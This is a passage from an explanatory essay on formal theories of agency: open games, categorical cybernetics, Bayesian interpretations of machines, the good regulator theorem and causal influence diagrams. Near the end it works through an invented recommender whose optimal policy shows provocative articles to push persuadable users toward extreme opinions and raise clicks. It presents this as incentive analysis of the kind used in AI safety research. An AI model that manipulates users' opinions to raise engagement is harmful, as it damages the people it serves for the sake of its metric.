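The dash marks the strategy that varies. Each player considers changing their own strategy while the other's stays fixed, and both must be satisfied. If both selection functions are argmax, this is the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, but the players can also have different kinds of goals. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma maximises their payoff, while player 2 accepts any move that is at least as good as cooperating. Player 1 defects, so player 2 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 2 accepts either move,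 so there are two equilibria.

Regrouping assigns several decisions to one player. The modeller gives a function from the old list of players to a new list, and each new player takes over the strategies and rewards of all the old players mapped to them. This only rearranges the wires on top of the arena. The function can also add a dummy player, who has exactly one strategy and never does anything.

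The top port can connect decisions at opposite ends of a long game, whereas ordinary composition joins only neighbours. The slides for a talk on *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* describe this as "agency is non-local". Regrouping is a special case of reparametrisation, which attaches any suitable lens to the top port. One such lens adds up a player's rewards from several rounds, so the selection function receives only the total. Another copies a single move into two places, which forces a player to act the same way in both. The paper uses this lens to model players who cannot tell two situations apart.

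### When two players become one

*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* uses two game trees to show why regrouping matters. In the first, three players each choose once between *L* and *R*, and players 1 and 3 always receive the same reward. The profile (*L*, *L*, *L*) is an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 3, 1). In the second, player 1 also makes player 3's decision, and the same moves are no longer an equilibrium.

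To see why, suppose that player 1 moves first, that *L* passes the next move to player 2, and that *R* passes it to player 3. The following payoffs produce the pattern:

| Moves | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays *L*, player 2 plays *L* | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays *L*, player 2 plays *R* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays *R*, player 3 plays *L* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays *R*, player 3 plays *R* | 2 | 0 | 2 |

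When everybody plans to play *L*, no player has a reason to switch alone. If player 1 switches to *R*, player 3 answers with *L* and player 1 gets 0 instead of 1. Player 2 would lose 3 by switching. Player 3 never gets to move, so switching makes no difference.

If player 1 also makes player 3's decision, player 1 has four strategies. Against player 2's *L*, they earn 1 for (*L*, *L*), 1 for (*L*, *R*), 0 for (*R*, *L*) and 2 for (*R*, *R*), so only (*R*, *R*) is acceptable. The moves and rewards are the same as before, and players 1 and 3 already had identical interests, but their two decisions can now change together. So in this framework, sharing a goal is not enough to make two decision-makers one agent.

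With these payoffs, a stricter solution concept would also remove the bad equilibrium, because player 3 would choose *R* if the game reached that move. But one player and two can differ even without threats or unreached moves. Suppose two people choose simultaneously, and each gets 1 if both play *L*, 2 if both play *R*, and 0 otherwise. Both playing *L* is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone, but a single person making both choices would choose *R* for both.

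The modeller decides which of these games to analyse. Both trees have the same branches and numbers on their leaves, and only the labels on the decisions differ. Given the labels, the modeller can use the theory to work out the equilibria, but not to check whether the labels are right.

### Why goals do not compose

A modeller can join arenas in sequence or in parallel, or offer a choice between them. In an external choice, the surroundings determine which arena the players face, so the players need a strategy for each one. In an internal choice, the players pick the arena and need a strategy only for that one. If there are several players, the modeller also has to specify how they pick. The paper's example is a majority vote, with a default arena if there is no majority.

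Goals combine much less freely than arenas. If the players stay separate, the Nash product extends sequential and parallel composition from arenas to complete games, but reparametrisation and the two kinds of choice have no such canonical extension. When a new player takes over the decisions of two old ones, the new player's goal determines which pairs of moves are acceptable. We cannot work out that goal from the old players' goals alone, because nothing determines how much each old player's payoff should count.

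Capucci and colleagues show this with the prisoner's dilemma. They keep the arena fixed and replace the two maximisers with one player who chooses both moves and maximises the sum of the payoffs. The solution changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which gives a total of 4. The same arena has other solutions if we attach other players to it:

| Who plays the prisoner's dilemma | Solution |
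|---|---|
| Two maximisers, each with their own move and payoff | Both defect |
| One maximiser who chooses both moves and adds the payoffs | Both cooperate |
| One maximiser who chooses both moves and counts player 1's payoff three times | Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates |
| One maximiser who chooses a single move that both positions must use | Both cooperate |

In the third row, the player gets 3 × 3 + 0 = 9 from the solution and 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 from mutual cooperation. The fourth row uses the lens that copies a move, which could represent two machines that run the same program if the player is choosing a program. The result is the same as in the second row, but here the player cooperates because it cannot make the two positions act differently. It would cooperate even if only one of the two payoffs counted.

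*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* therefore recommends building a game in two steps. The modeller first completes the arena, including any regrouping, and then gives each player a selection function. The order matters because a player's goal has to apply to all the strategies the player ends up with. In practice the second step is often easy because every player gets argmax, but the mathematical status of giving every player argmax was still an open question in 2021.

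### Groups treated as one agent

This bears on the firm, one of the hard cases described earlier. The Nash product of two selection functions is also a selection function. It takes a function from pairs of moves to pairs of rewards and returns the acceptable pairs of moves. A modeller can therefore put a box around two people and treat it as a single decision-maker, and nobody can tell from the box's type how many people are inside.

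But a group formed in this way need not behave like its members. It may be unable to choose anything, as in the penalty kick, where the goalkeeper and the kicker have no equilibrium in pure strategies. It may also choose an outcome that every member likes less than another available outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Ghani and colleagues give this as a reason for allowing goals other than maximisation, because a theory that composes players has to allow for groups that do not maximise.

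A group can even fail to have consistent preferences about results. Suppose two shops each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both open or both stay closed, they split the week's trade and get 1 each. If only one opens, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both opening is an equilibrium, because a shop that closed would lose its share, but both staying closed is not, because either shop could gain by opening. Yet both situations give the same payoffs. A maximiser with any ranking of payoff pairs would accept both or reject both, so no such ranking describes the pair's behaviour.

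We could avoid this conclusion by counting the opening hours as part of the result, since a suitable ranking might then exist. But the same step would work for any choice, because every choice is a choice about results if the results include the choice. Whether a group has coherent goals therefore depends partly on which of its effects the modeller decides to record.

An economist who models a firm as maximising profit groups all its employees' decisions together and attaches argmax to the group. This assumes that the firm has resolved its internal conflicts. If the employees are instead pursuing their own bonuses, the appropriate description is the Nash product of their goals, and the firm as a whole may not maximise any quantity.

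### Learners as players

Capucci and colleagues use the same construction for systems that learn. They call the general theory categorical cybernetics, a term dating from 2019. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics' *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022) defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems. In each case, a process exchanges information with its surroundings through its sides and with a controller through its top.

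In a neural network, the weights enter through the top port, data flow forwards, and a backward pass returns a proposed change to the weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is a lens attached to the top port. Its forward part passes the weights on unchanged. Its backward part takes a weight *p* and a gradient *g*, which measures how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and returns *p* − *αg*, where *α* is the step size. With a weight of 2, a gradient of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1.7.

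Capucci and colleagues apply this to generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces fake images, and a discriminator assigns each image a cost, ideally low for realistic images. The generator uses gradient descent to reduce the cost of its fakes, while the discriminator uses gradient ascent to increase it. Both networks receive the same training signal, but each has a different optimizer on top of it.

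The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for the fake images and once for the real ones. To make both copies the same player, Capucci and colleagues give them the same weights and add up the changes that come back. Engineers call this weight tying, and it corresponds to requiring a player in a game to make the same move in two places.

In this picture, gradient descent is the controller of a network, and the network itself is part of the arena. Fixing the weights after training turns the parametrised lens into an ordinary lens, which is a zero-player game, so the trained model contains no player, however purposefully it behaves. But if we instead treated the same model's responses as strategies and attached a selection function to them, the model would be a player.

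Capucci and colleagues remark that agency is a property of the *model* of a system, not of the system itself. The mathematics is consistent with this, because every parametrised process is also an ordinary process with its inputs arranged differently. The modeller decides whether an input is a strategy or part of the state by drawing its wire at the top or at the side. This supports Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on a frame of reference, at least for this way of describing systems.

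### Moving the players' reasoning inside the system

Capucci, one of the inventors of the repaired theory, soon objected in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (2023) that open games with agency "have no agents". In categorical cybernetics, an agent is supposed to be a process attached to the top of the arena, as gradient descent is, but a selection function is only a label on the top port. Somebody outside the game has to gather up the whole arena, apply the selection function and read off the equilibria, so the players' reasoning is not part of the game. The title takes "diegetic" from the study of narrative, where it describes whatever exists inside the world of a story, such as dialogue but not a voiceover.

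Capucci solves this by changing what travels backwards. In an ordinary open game, a player receives the reward for the moves that were actually made. This is not enough to decide whether another strategy would have been better. In the new version, the whole payoff function travels backwards, and each player receives the part that depends on their own strategy. If the current strategies are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ and the payoff function is *u*, the players receive

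*u*(−, *σ*₂) and *u*(*σ*₁, −).

Capucci calls the operation that splits the payoff function in this way the Nashator. Each player is now a lens whose backward part takes the current strategy and the payoff function it receives, and returns the set of strategies the player would like to switch to. Together, these parts turn a strategy profile into the set of best responses to it. Capucci proves that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it belongs to its own set of best responses.

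We can run this process on the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each receives a function that gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so the process returns "both defect". If both defect, each receives a function that gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the process returns "both defect" again, which makes it the equilibrium. When both defect, the Nashator leaves out the payoff table's entry for mutual cooperation, so neither player receives the information that both would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

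The Nashator also determines who counts as one player. Composing all the rules before adding the feedback produces a coalition that can consider joint changes of strategy, while adding feedback to each piece before composing produces separate players who can consider only their own changes. Capucci observes that there is always a canonical way to break up a coalition but not to form one, because forming one would require its members to agree on how to share the payoffs.

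Learners that use gradients do not have this problem. The gradient for two sets of weights is the gradient for the first set together with the gradient for the second, so splitting it loses no information. If two networks descend the same loss with the same step size, they take the same step as a single network containing all their weights. We can therefore call them one learner or two without changing the result, whereas treating the players of a game as one player or two can change whether they cooperate or defect.

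Capucci's version includes the players' reasoning in the model, but the modeller still has to specify the number of players, their goals and where to split the feedback. In its simplest form, it also requires all games to share one set of payoffs, although games with different numbers of players naturally need different sets. Capucci concedes that this requirement defeats the point of compositionality, and sketches a more flexible version.

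### Is an agent its selection function?

Capucci presents his construction as realising an older idea, that agents *are* their selection functions, and credits that idea to *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015), by Hedges and four co-authors. That paper models an agent with a quantifier, which is similar to a selection function but returns acceptable *outcomes* instead of acceptable moves. The difference hardly matters for a maximiser, but some agents need a selection function. In the meeting game, if the other person goes to *B* whatever the player does, a player who wants to match accepts *B* and rejects *A*, even though the outcome is *B* in both cases. The pair of shops is another example.

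The idea helps us study an unfamiliar agent. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a warehouse. The continuation can describe the physical results of each route, such as how many parcels the robot delivers and how many people it knocks over. We can measure these results without knowing the robot's preferences, and then learn its selection function by putting it in warehouses with different layouts. If the continuation gives the robot's utility instead, we cannot describe its situation until we know its preferences, and we cannot vary the two separately.

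Having a selection function is not evidence that something is an agent. A selection function may ignore the continuation and always return the same move. A rock that blocks a pipe has a selection function like this, as does the thermostat that keeps switching on a rewired heater. We can therefore use selection functions to distinguish one agent from another once we have decided that they are agents. To test for agency, we would have to add a requirement, for instance that the acceptable moves change when their consequences change. Even then, a selection function describes what an agent would do under every possible continuation, and we can observe only a few of them.

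Ordinary maximisation is general enough to reproduce any agent's behaviour in a single fixed situation, if we choose the utility function carefully. But when the same agent faces different continuations, it fails for goals such as matching, unless the utility function can depend on the agent's own move as well as on the result.

### Agents that only predict

*The algebra of predicting agents* (Bolt, Hedges and Winschel, 2018) studies perhaps the simplest goal an agent could have, predicting a future value correctly. The selection function for this goal is fix, which also produced coordination in the meeting game. The agent's announced prediction can influence the result. If forecasting a bank run would cause one and forecasting calm would prevent it, either forecast would be correct, and an agent that only wants to predict correctly has no reason to prefer either.

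Ordinary pieces of the diagrams can bend a wire backwards, but not forwards again. A predictor can bend it forwards by guessing a value that has not been produced yet. If we connect a predictor to an ordinary backward bend, we get a component that takes in a value and outputs a guess at that value. In equilibrium the guess is correct, so the component seems to do the same thing as a plain wire.

Bolt and colleagues found that the two are nevertheless not interchangeable. They tried treating two components as equivalent if they behave identically in every equilibrium, but components that are equivalent in this sense can give larger games different equilibria. Suppose a player sends a whole number from 1 to 10 and is paid whatever number reaches the other end. If a plain wire carries the number, the player sends 10. If the wire is replaced with a predictor that passes on its own guess, and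 the guess is 3, the player gets 3 whatever they send. Sending 3 is therefore a best response, and the predictor has no reason to change its guess because it is correct. The same holds for every other number, so there are ten equilibria instead of one.

Here a player and a piece of machinery do differ mathematically, because the predictor has ten strategies and can be wrong, while the wire has only one strategy, which is always correct. But the modeller still chose which of the two to put in the diagram. Watching a real component in equilibrium would not show which one it is, because both pass on the correct number. An experimenter would have to change the incoming number unexpectedly and see whether the outgoing number changed with it.

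## Can category theory say where an agent ends and its environment begins?

Before an experimenter can tell a predictor from a wire, somebody has to decide where the component stops and its surroundings start. In a string diagram, the edge of a box settles this. Physical systems do not come with boxes around them, and researchers use the word "boundary" for three different things:

- an interface that the modeller declares
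- a separation between inside and outside that somebody finds by studying a system's dynamics, meaning how its variables change and affect one another
- a line that depends on how an observer chooses to describe the system.

Category theorists have worked mostly on interfaces. They have also developed tests for whether we can describe the thing inside a given boundary as having beliefs and goals, but these tests do not find the boundary.

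### Interfaces as polynomials

The interface of an open game consists of four fixed sets, so the set of values that can come back never depends on the move just made. In many real devices, the available inputs vary with the device's output. Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, describe a coin jar that accepts a penny, nickel, dime or quarter when its slot is open and nothing when it is closed. They write this interface as *y*⁴ + *y*⁰, or *y*⁴ + 1. Each term stands for an output, which they call a position, and its exponent counts the inputs available there, which they call directions.

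The *y* is a placeholder for a set. Suppose the jar holds up to three coins and closes when full, so it has four internal states. Replacing *y* with 4 gives 4⁴ + 1 = 257, the number of ways a single state could behave. There are 256 ways for a state to show "open" and assign a next state to each of the four coins, and one way for it to show "closed" and wait. To describe the jar completely, we pick one of these 257 behaviours for each state. We pick "open, and any coin adds one to the count" for zero, one or two coins, and "closed" for three.

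Someone looking at the slot cannot tell an empty jar from one holding two coins. Niu and Spivak still require the available inputs to depend only on what is visible. They argue that an interface should capture all of a system's interaction with the outside world. If the available inputs changed, an outsider could detect the change, so the position must have changed too.

This is a useful check on a modeller's work, but it does not find boundaries. If somebody can also shake coins out of the jar, the interface above is incomplete, and the algebra would not reveal the mistake. The modeller can also put two systems side by side and treat them as one, or wrap a system in a new interface that hides some of its inputs and outputs. The wrapper is a generalised lens, in which the values that can come back depend on the position sent forward.

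Niu and Spivak use polynomials to model decision-making agents, but the coin jar also has a polynomial. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) uses the same notation for genes and for the capabilities of language-model agents, but cautions that the correspondence is between their interfaces, not their mechanisms.

### Players who revise their strategies

The Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022) puts players who learn behind interfaces of this kind. A player has a set of strategies, a weight on each one, a rule for turning the weights into a definite way of playing, and a rule for valuing the results. As in Capucci's version of open games, the player receives the payoffs for all the available moves after each round. The weights then change to

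new weight of *s* = (what *s* would have earned) / (the total for all strategies).

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma start by cooperating, and each always plays the strategy with the greatest weight. After the first round, the payoffs of 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting give weights of 2/5 and 3/5, so both defect in the second round. The weights then become 0 and 1, and both players keep defecting. The weights are undefined if every strategy would have earned zero.

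The category is "dynamic" because its arrows have states that change with use. Players combine in sequence and in parallel, and any combination is again a player. The pair above, for example, forms a single player with four joint strategies, and after the first round its weight on "both defect" is 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. Capucci's Nashator, described earlier, splits the payoffs between the two original players. Learning changes only the weights. The modeller fixes the strategies, the valuation and the number of players in advance, so a player's boundary never moves.

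### Looking for a boundary in the dynamics

A well-known way to find a boundary is to look for a Markov blanket. The idea comes from work on the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, set out a recent version of the condition. It divides the variables into external ones *η*, sensory ones *s*, active ones *a* and internal ones *μ*, and requires their long-run distribution to satisfy

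*p*(*η*, *s*, *a*, *μ*) = *p*(*η* | *s*, *a*) *p*(*μ* | *s*, *a*) *p*(*s*, *a*).

Once we know the sensory and active variables, which form the Markov blanket, learning about the outside gives us no further information about the inside. We could check this by measurement if the system settles into a stable long-run distribution. But many things that are not agents also meet this condition. For example, if the particles of a rock affect only their neighbours, and the rock is in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, its outer layer is a Markov blanket.

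*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also treats the boundary as something to derive. It proposes searching jointly over boundary and internal variables for the choice that optimises physical efficiency, excluding disconnected collections of parts. This would at least stop a modeller from drawing the boundary wherever was convenient.

### When can we read a machine as a reasoner?

Researchers who apply category theory to dynamics mostly ask what we can say about a system once we have separated it from its surroundings. They take inspiration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested treating a system as an agent when this improves our predictions of its behaviour. Virgo and colleagues instead require that the beliefs we attribute to a system change according to Bayes' rule.

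Their machine has a set of states, a set of inputs, and a probability *γ*(*y*′ | *y*, *s*) of moving from state *y* to state *y*′ when it receives the input *s*. An interpretation adds two things:

- a model *κ*(*h*′, *s* | *h*) of an imagined world, which gives the probability that the world moves from hidden state *h* to *h*′ and sends the input *s*
- an interpretation map *ψ*(*h* | *y*), which gives the probability of *h* according to the belief we attribute to the machine in state *y*.

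Let *J*(*h*′, *s* | *y*) be the sum over *h* of *ψ*(*h* | *y*) *κ*(*h*′, *s* | *h*). This is the probability, according to the belief in state *y*, that the world will next be in *h*′ and send *s*. Let *J*(*s* | *y*) be the total over all *h*′. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever *γ*(*y*′ | *y*, *s*) > 0,

*J*(*h*′, *s* | *y*) = *J*(*s* | *y*) *ψ*(*h*′ | *y*′) for every *h*′.

If we divide both sides by *J*(*s* | *y*), the condition requires the new state to carry the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the input *s*.

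A thermostat is a small example. It has two states, "on" and "off". It goes to "on" whenever its sensor reads "cold" and to "off" whenever the sensor reads "warm". Imagine a world in which the room is cold or warm with equal probability each minute, regardless of the past, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. The probability that the room is cold and the reading is "cold" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the overall probability of the reading "cold" is 0.5. The belief after this reading must therefore be 0.4/0.5 = 80% that the room is cold. The thermostat is now in the state "on", so the interpretation is consistent if "on" stands for this belief and "off" for its opposite. But other imagined worlds work equally well:

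| Sensor in the imagined world | Belief attributed to "on" | Belief attributed to "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 80% sure the room is cold | 80% sure the room is warm |
| Always right | Certain the room is cold | Certain the room is warm |
| Always wrong | Certain the room is warm | Certain the room is cold |

No measurement of the thermostat's inner workings could show which row is right. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the right interpretation might depend on something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history. The real room does not matter either, because the condition involves only the machine and the imagined world. A machine can therefore have beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

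### Do trivial interpretations slip through?

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, because it is consistent with a world that has only one hidden state and so nothing to learn about. The existence of an interpretation is therefore not evidence that a machine is an agent. We could require a non-trivial interpretation, in which different states of the machine carry different beliefs, but this rules out some machines without ruling out the ones we want to exclude.

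An ordinary light switch meets the condition because it has the same two states and transitions as the thermostat, with pushes from a finger in place of sensor readings. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite-state machine can move from any state to any other on any input, however improbably, every state must carry the same belief. A thermostat that ends up in the wrong state once in a million readings therefore has only trivial interpretations and fails the condition. Most physical devices have some noise, so the exact condition would exclude nearly everything. A version for approximate reasoning might fix this, but Virgo and colleagues left it to later work.

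The condition also doesn't constrain how the machine responds to inputs that the imagined world treats as impossible. If *J*(*s* | *y*) = 0, both sides of the condition are zero, whatever the machine does after receiving *s*. Suppose a rock can lie on either of two faces, and in the imagined world nobody ever kicks it. We can say that the rock is certain it will rain in Paris tomorrow when it lies on one face, and certain it won't when it lies on the other. This interpretation is non-trivial, and it is consistent because an undisturbed rock stays on the same face and so keeps the same belief. If the imagined world allowed kicks that could leave the rock on either face, both faces would have to carry the same belief. Virgo and colleagues mention adding a condition on impossible inputs, but do not adopt one.

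The approach is more convincing for machines that accumulate evidence. One example in the paper is a machine that counts two kinds of input, such as heads and tails. We can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin. We can also interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time, because this requires only the difference between the two counts. The machine's inner workings restrict the possible interpretations here, but not to a single one.

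### Adding goals and actions

A reasoner that never acts is not an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, therefore extend the method to machines with outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the state of the world directly. It specifies the hidden states, the available actions, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. We can read a machine as solving such a problem if two conditions hold:

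1. Its states carry beliefs that update consistently, taking its own actions into account.
2. In every state *m*, its output *ω*(*m*) is the best action given the belief in that state: *ω*(*m*) = *π*\*(*ψ*(*m*)), where *π*\* is the optimal policy.

Biehl and Virgo propose that an agent is a pair consisting of a machine and a decision problem it solves. They show that such pairs exist by using a problem Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s, which has two hidden states and two actions. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of one of the hidden states. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and the other otherwise.

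The rewards exist only in the interpretation and the machine never receives them, so we can attribute different goals to the same machine. The thermostat acts optimally for the goal of heating cold rooms if "on" means "probably cold", and for the goal of heating warm rooms if "on" means "certainly warm". A rock with only one possible output solves any decision problem that offers a single action.

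Rewiring the heater changes the room and not the thermostat, so we can still interpret the thermostat as an agent, now with a false model of what its actions do. A trained model with frozen weights could also qualify, because Biehl and Virgo's definition doesn't depend on how a machine was created. They contrast it with Kenton and colleagues' definition, which does. But the machine has to update its beliefs exactly and act optimally in every state, and hardly any trained model would do this on a problem of realistic size.

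Biehl and Virgo say explicitly that they do not look for the machine's boundary. They assume that somebody has already separated the machine from the rest of the world and identified its inputs and outputs, and that we know its internal dynamics. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) drops the last assumption and interprets only externally observable behaviour, which would suit an outsider without access to a system's internals. It still needs a boundary to determine which behaviour is external.

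### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their proof covered only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, and researchers in artificial life have since built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) weaken what counts as having a model to get a version of the claim that holds for every regulator.

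They assume that time moves in steps, that nothing happens by chance, and that we know how the agent and its environment affect each other. The agent may observe only part of its environment. An observer represents the goal by choosing a "good set" *G* of combined states of the agent and the environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set *R* inside *G* that the combined system never leaves once it has entered. When the agent is in state *x*, we attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*.

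Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 21 degrees or below, turns it off at 23 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 25 degrees. The system can settle into a cycle: on at 21, on at 22, off at 23, off at 22, and back to on at 21. We can take these four combinations of heater state and temperature as *R*. "On" then stands for the belief that the temperature is 21 or 22, and "off" for the belief that it is 22 or 23.

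When the thermostat is "on", one minute of heating changes its belief from "21 or 22" to "22 or 23". If the sensor then reports at least 23, only 23 is possible, and the thermostat switches to "off". The belief attached to "off" is "22 or 23", which is vaguer than necessary. Virgo and colleagues allow this on the grounds that a reasoner may forget what it does not need. They prove that an agent is a good regulator, for a given *G* and *R*, exactly when these beliefs update consistently, are free of contradiction in at least one state, and always imply that the goal is met.

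The proof takes only a few lines, because the beliefs are the set *R* described in other words. The theorem is correspondingly weak as a test for agency:

- A doorstop passes. It has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes. The rock that blocks a pipe passes in the same way.
- The agent need succeed from only one starting point. A heater stuck on "off" is a good regulator of a room that happens to stay at 20 degrees.
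- The beliefs depend on the choice of *R*. In the example, the largest possible *R* pairs "on" with every temperature from 19 to 24, and "off" with every temperature from 20 to 25.

Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with each clue. They suggest the difference is how closely a system's state is intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet have a way to measure this.

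The theorem also cannot determine which side of the boundary the agent is on. The definition treats the agent and the environment alike, apart from a detail about timing that could have been reversed. In the example, we could say that the *room* has beliefs about the thermostat: at 21 degrees it is certain that the thermostat is on, at 23 it is certain that it is off, and at 22 it is unsure. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry in calling only one side a regulator and explain it as a stance that an observer takes.

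### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

Abel and colleagues, who argue that agency is frame-dependent, go further and call the observer's choices arbitrary. Besides Bohr's stick, they use an example from reinforcement learning. We could draw an agent's boundary around a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. According to a 2019 result they cite, this choice can change the agent's optimal policy.

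Whether the rewired thermostat failed to adapt depends on where we draw the boundary. If the heater is outside it, the thermostat failed to adapt to a change in its environment. If the heater is inside, somebody altered the agent itself, and there was nothing for it to adapt to. Similarly, a frozen model looks adaptive if we count the training process as part of the system, and much less so if we do not. Abel and colleagues add that observers can disagree about adaptivity even when the boundary is fixed. For example, a policy that always gives the same output for the same input responds to its surroundings, but the policy itself never changes.

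However, moving a boundary does not always remove an agent. Whether or not we include Bohr's stick, the person holding it is an agent. Abel and colleagues grant that a different boundary may pick out a different agent, and they also rely on the other three conditions. But they make claims about these conditions only for "many" or "nearly all" systems, or state only that problem cases exist. Some systems might therefore still count as agents in every reasonable frame. To exclude them, we would need to define a reasonable frame.

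They also move too quickly from "depends on a choice" to "depends on an arbitrary choice". An observer who has fixed a machine and an imagined world cannot attribute just any beliefs to the machine, because most interpretation maps are inconsistent. Virgo and colleagues (2025) agree that the observer is essential but deny that the choice is arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. If one frame predicted a system's behaviour much better than its rivals, the choice would not be arbitrary. I think their argument shows that a claim about agency should state its frame, but not that all frames are equally good.

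### What could we do with an unlabelled system?

Suppose an engineer has a complete record of every variable in a running computer system and wants to know whether the system contains an agent. Polynomial interfaces and the Topos Institute's category would not help, because the engineer would first have to supply the interfaces or the players. To apply the good regulator theorem, the engineer would have to supply both a boundary and a goal. Frame-dependence lists choices to report but gives no procedure for making them.

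A search for Markov blankets could suggest where to divide the system, but not which pieces are agents. If the engineer knew the dynamics of each piece, they could then use the interpretation approach to get a definite answer about whether it counts as an agent. In its present form, the approach would classify light switches as agents but not noisy thermostats.

Virgo and colleagues suggest trying to eliminate the observer by studying every possible division into agent and environment, every goal and every way of achieving it. Even with 20 variables, there are about a million ways to choose which ones belong to the agent, before we consider any goals. An exhaustive search would also include interpretations in which a doorstop is an agent or a room has beliefs about its thermostat, so it would need a score to rank the results. Virgo and colleagues propose developing such scores but do not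 supply one.

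## How does a causal influence diagram show what an AI system has an incentive to do?

In a causal influence diagram, as in an open game, the modeller has to identify the agent. The graph then shows which variables the agent could have reason to learn about, respond to or control. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues gave rules for reading the graph when one agent makes a single decision.

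### The diagram and the model behind it

A causal influence diagram has nodes for decisions, utilities and chance events, and the arrows between them cannot form a loop. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

Consider a system that recommends articles. It has four variables, and the numbers are invented:

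- *T* is the type of user. 10% of users already hold extreme opinions, 50% are persuadable and 40% are firm moderates.
- *D* is the system's decision to show a provocative article or a mild one.
- *O* is the user's opinion afterwards. It is extreme if it was extreme already, or if the user is persuadable and saw the provocative article.
- *U* is the utility, which is 1 if the user clicks on a later article and 0 otherwise. The chance of a click is 0.9 for users with extreme opinions and 0.5 for everybody else.

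The diagram consists of the labeled nodes and the arrows *T* → *O*, *D* → *O* and *O* → *U*. Adding the numbers gives a structural causal influence model, a structural causal model that lacks an equation for the decision. The agent supplies this equation by choosing a policy, which can use the values the agent observes and some random noise. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

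Our system has no information links, so it can only choose an article without knowing anything about the user. The provocative article leaves 60% of users with extreme opinions, and the mild one leaves 10%. The chances of a click are

provocative: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

mild: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

The optimal policy is to show everybody the provocative article. The analysis describes only optimal policies, so it is a guide to the behaviour of systems that are good at their task. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) states this as an assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

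### Why the arrows must be causal

Two causal influence diagrams can give the same probabilities but imply different incentives. Suppose that each article always produced the same opinion, and that clicks depended only on opinions. A diagram with the arrows *D* → *O* and *D* → *U* would then fit the data as well as one with *D* → *O* and *O* → *U*, whatever policy the system followed. In the first diagram, opinions have no effect on clicks, so it implies that the system has no incentive to influence opinions. To find out which diagram is right, we would have to change people's opinions without changing the article.

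Everitt and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that three of their four concepts require the true causal structure. Value of information does not, because a variable can be informative without causing anything. They note that designers often know part of the structure already, since they choose what the system observes and its objective. But designers do not control how articles affect people's opinions, and even a diagram that looks correct can mislead if it leaves out how the agent's policy adapts.

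### What would the agent like to know?

A variable *X* has value of information if the agent could expect more utility by observing it before deciding. Formally, let *V*\*(*X* → *D*) be the expected utility of an optimal policy when there is an information link from *X*, and let *V*\*(no link) be the same quantity without the link. Then *X* has value of information if

*V*\*(*X* → *D*) > *V*\*(no link).

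The definition excludes variables that the decision affects, since observing them first would create a loop.

The graphical criterion uses d-separation, a test of whether information can flow between variables given what is already known. Information flows along a chain *A* → *B* → *C*, or out of a common cause *A* ← *B* → *C*, unless we know *B*. It does not flow through a common effect *A* → *B* ← *C* unless we know *B* or something that *B* causes. For example, burglaries and earthquakes may be unrelated, but if both can set off an alarm and the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. *X* can have value of information in a graph exactly when information can flow from *X* to a utility node that the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

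*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The right amount depends on the user's physical activity. The program cannot observe that activity, but it can observe a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count. Physical activity and the step count can both have value of information, but the distance estimate cannot, because it adds nothing once the program has the step count.

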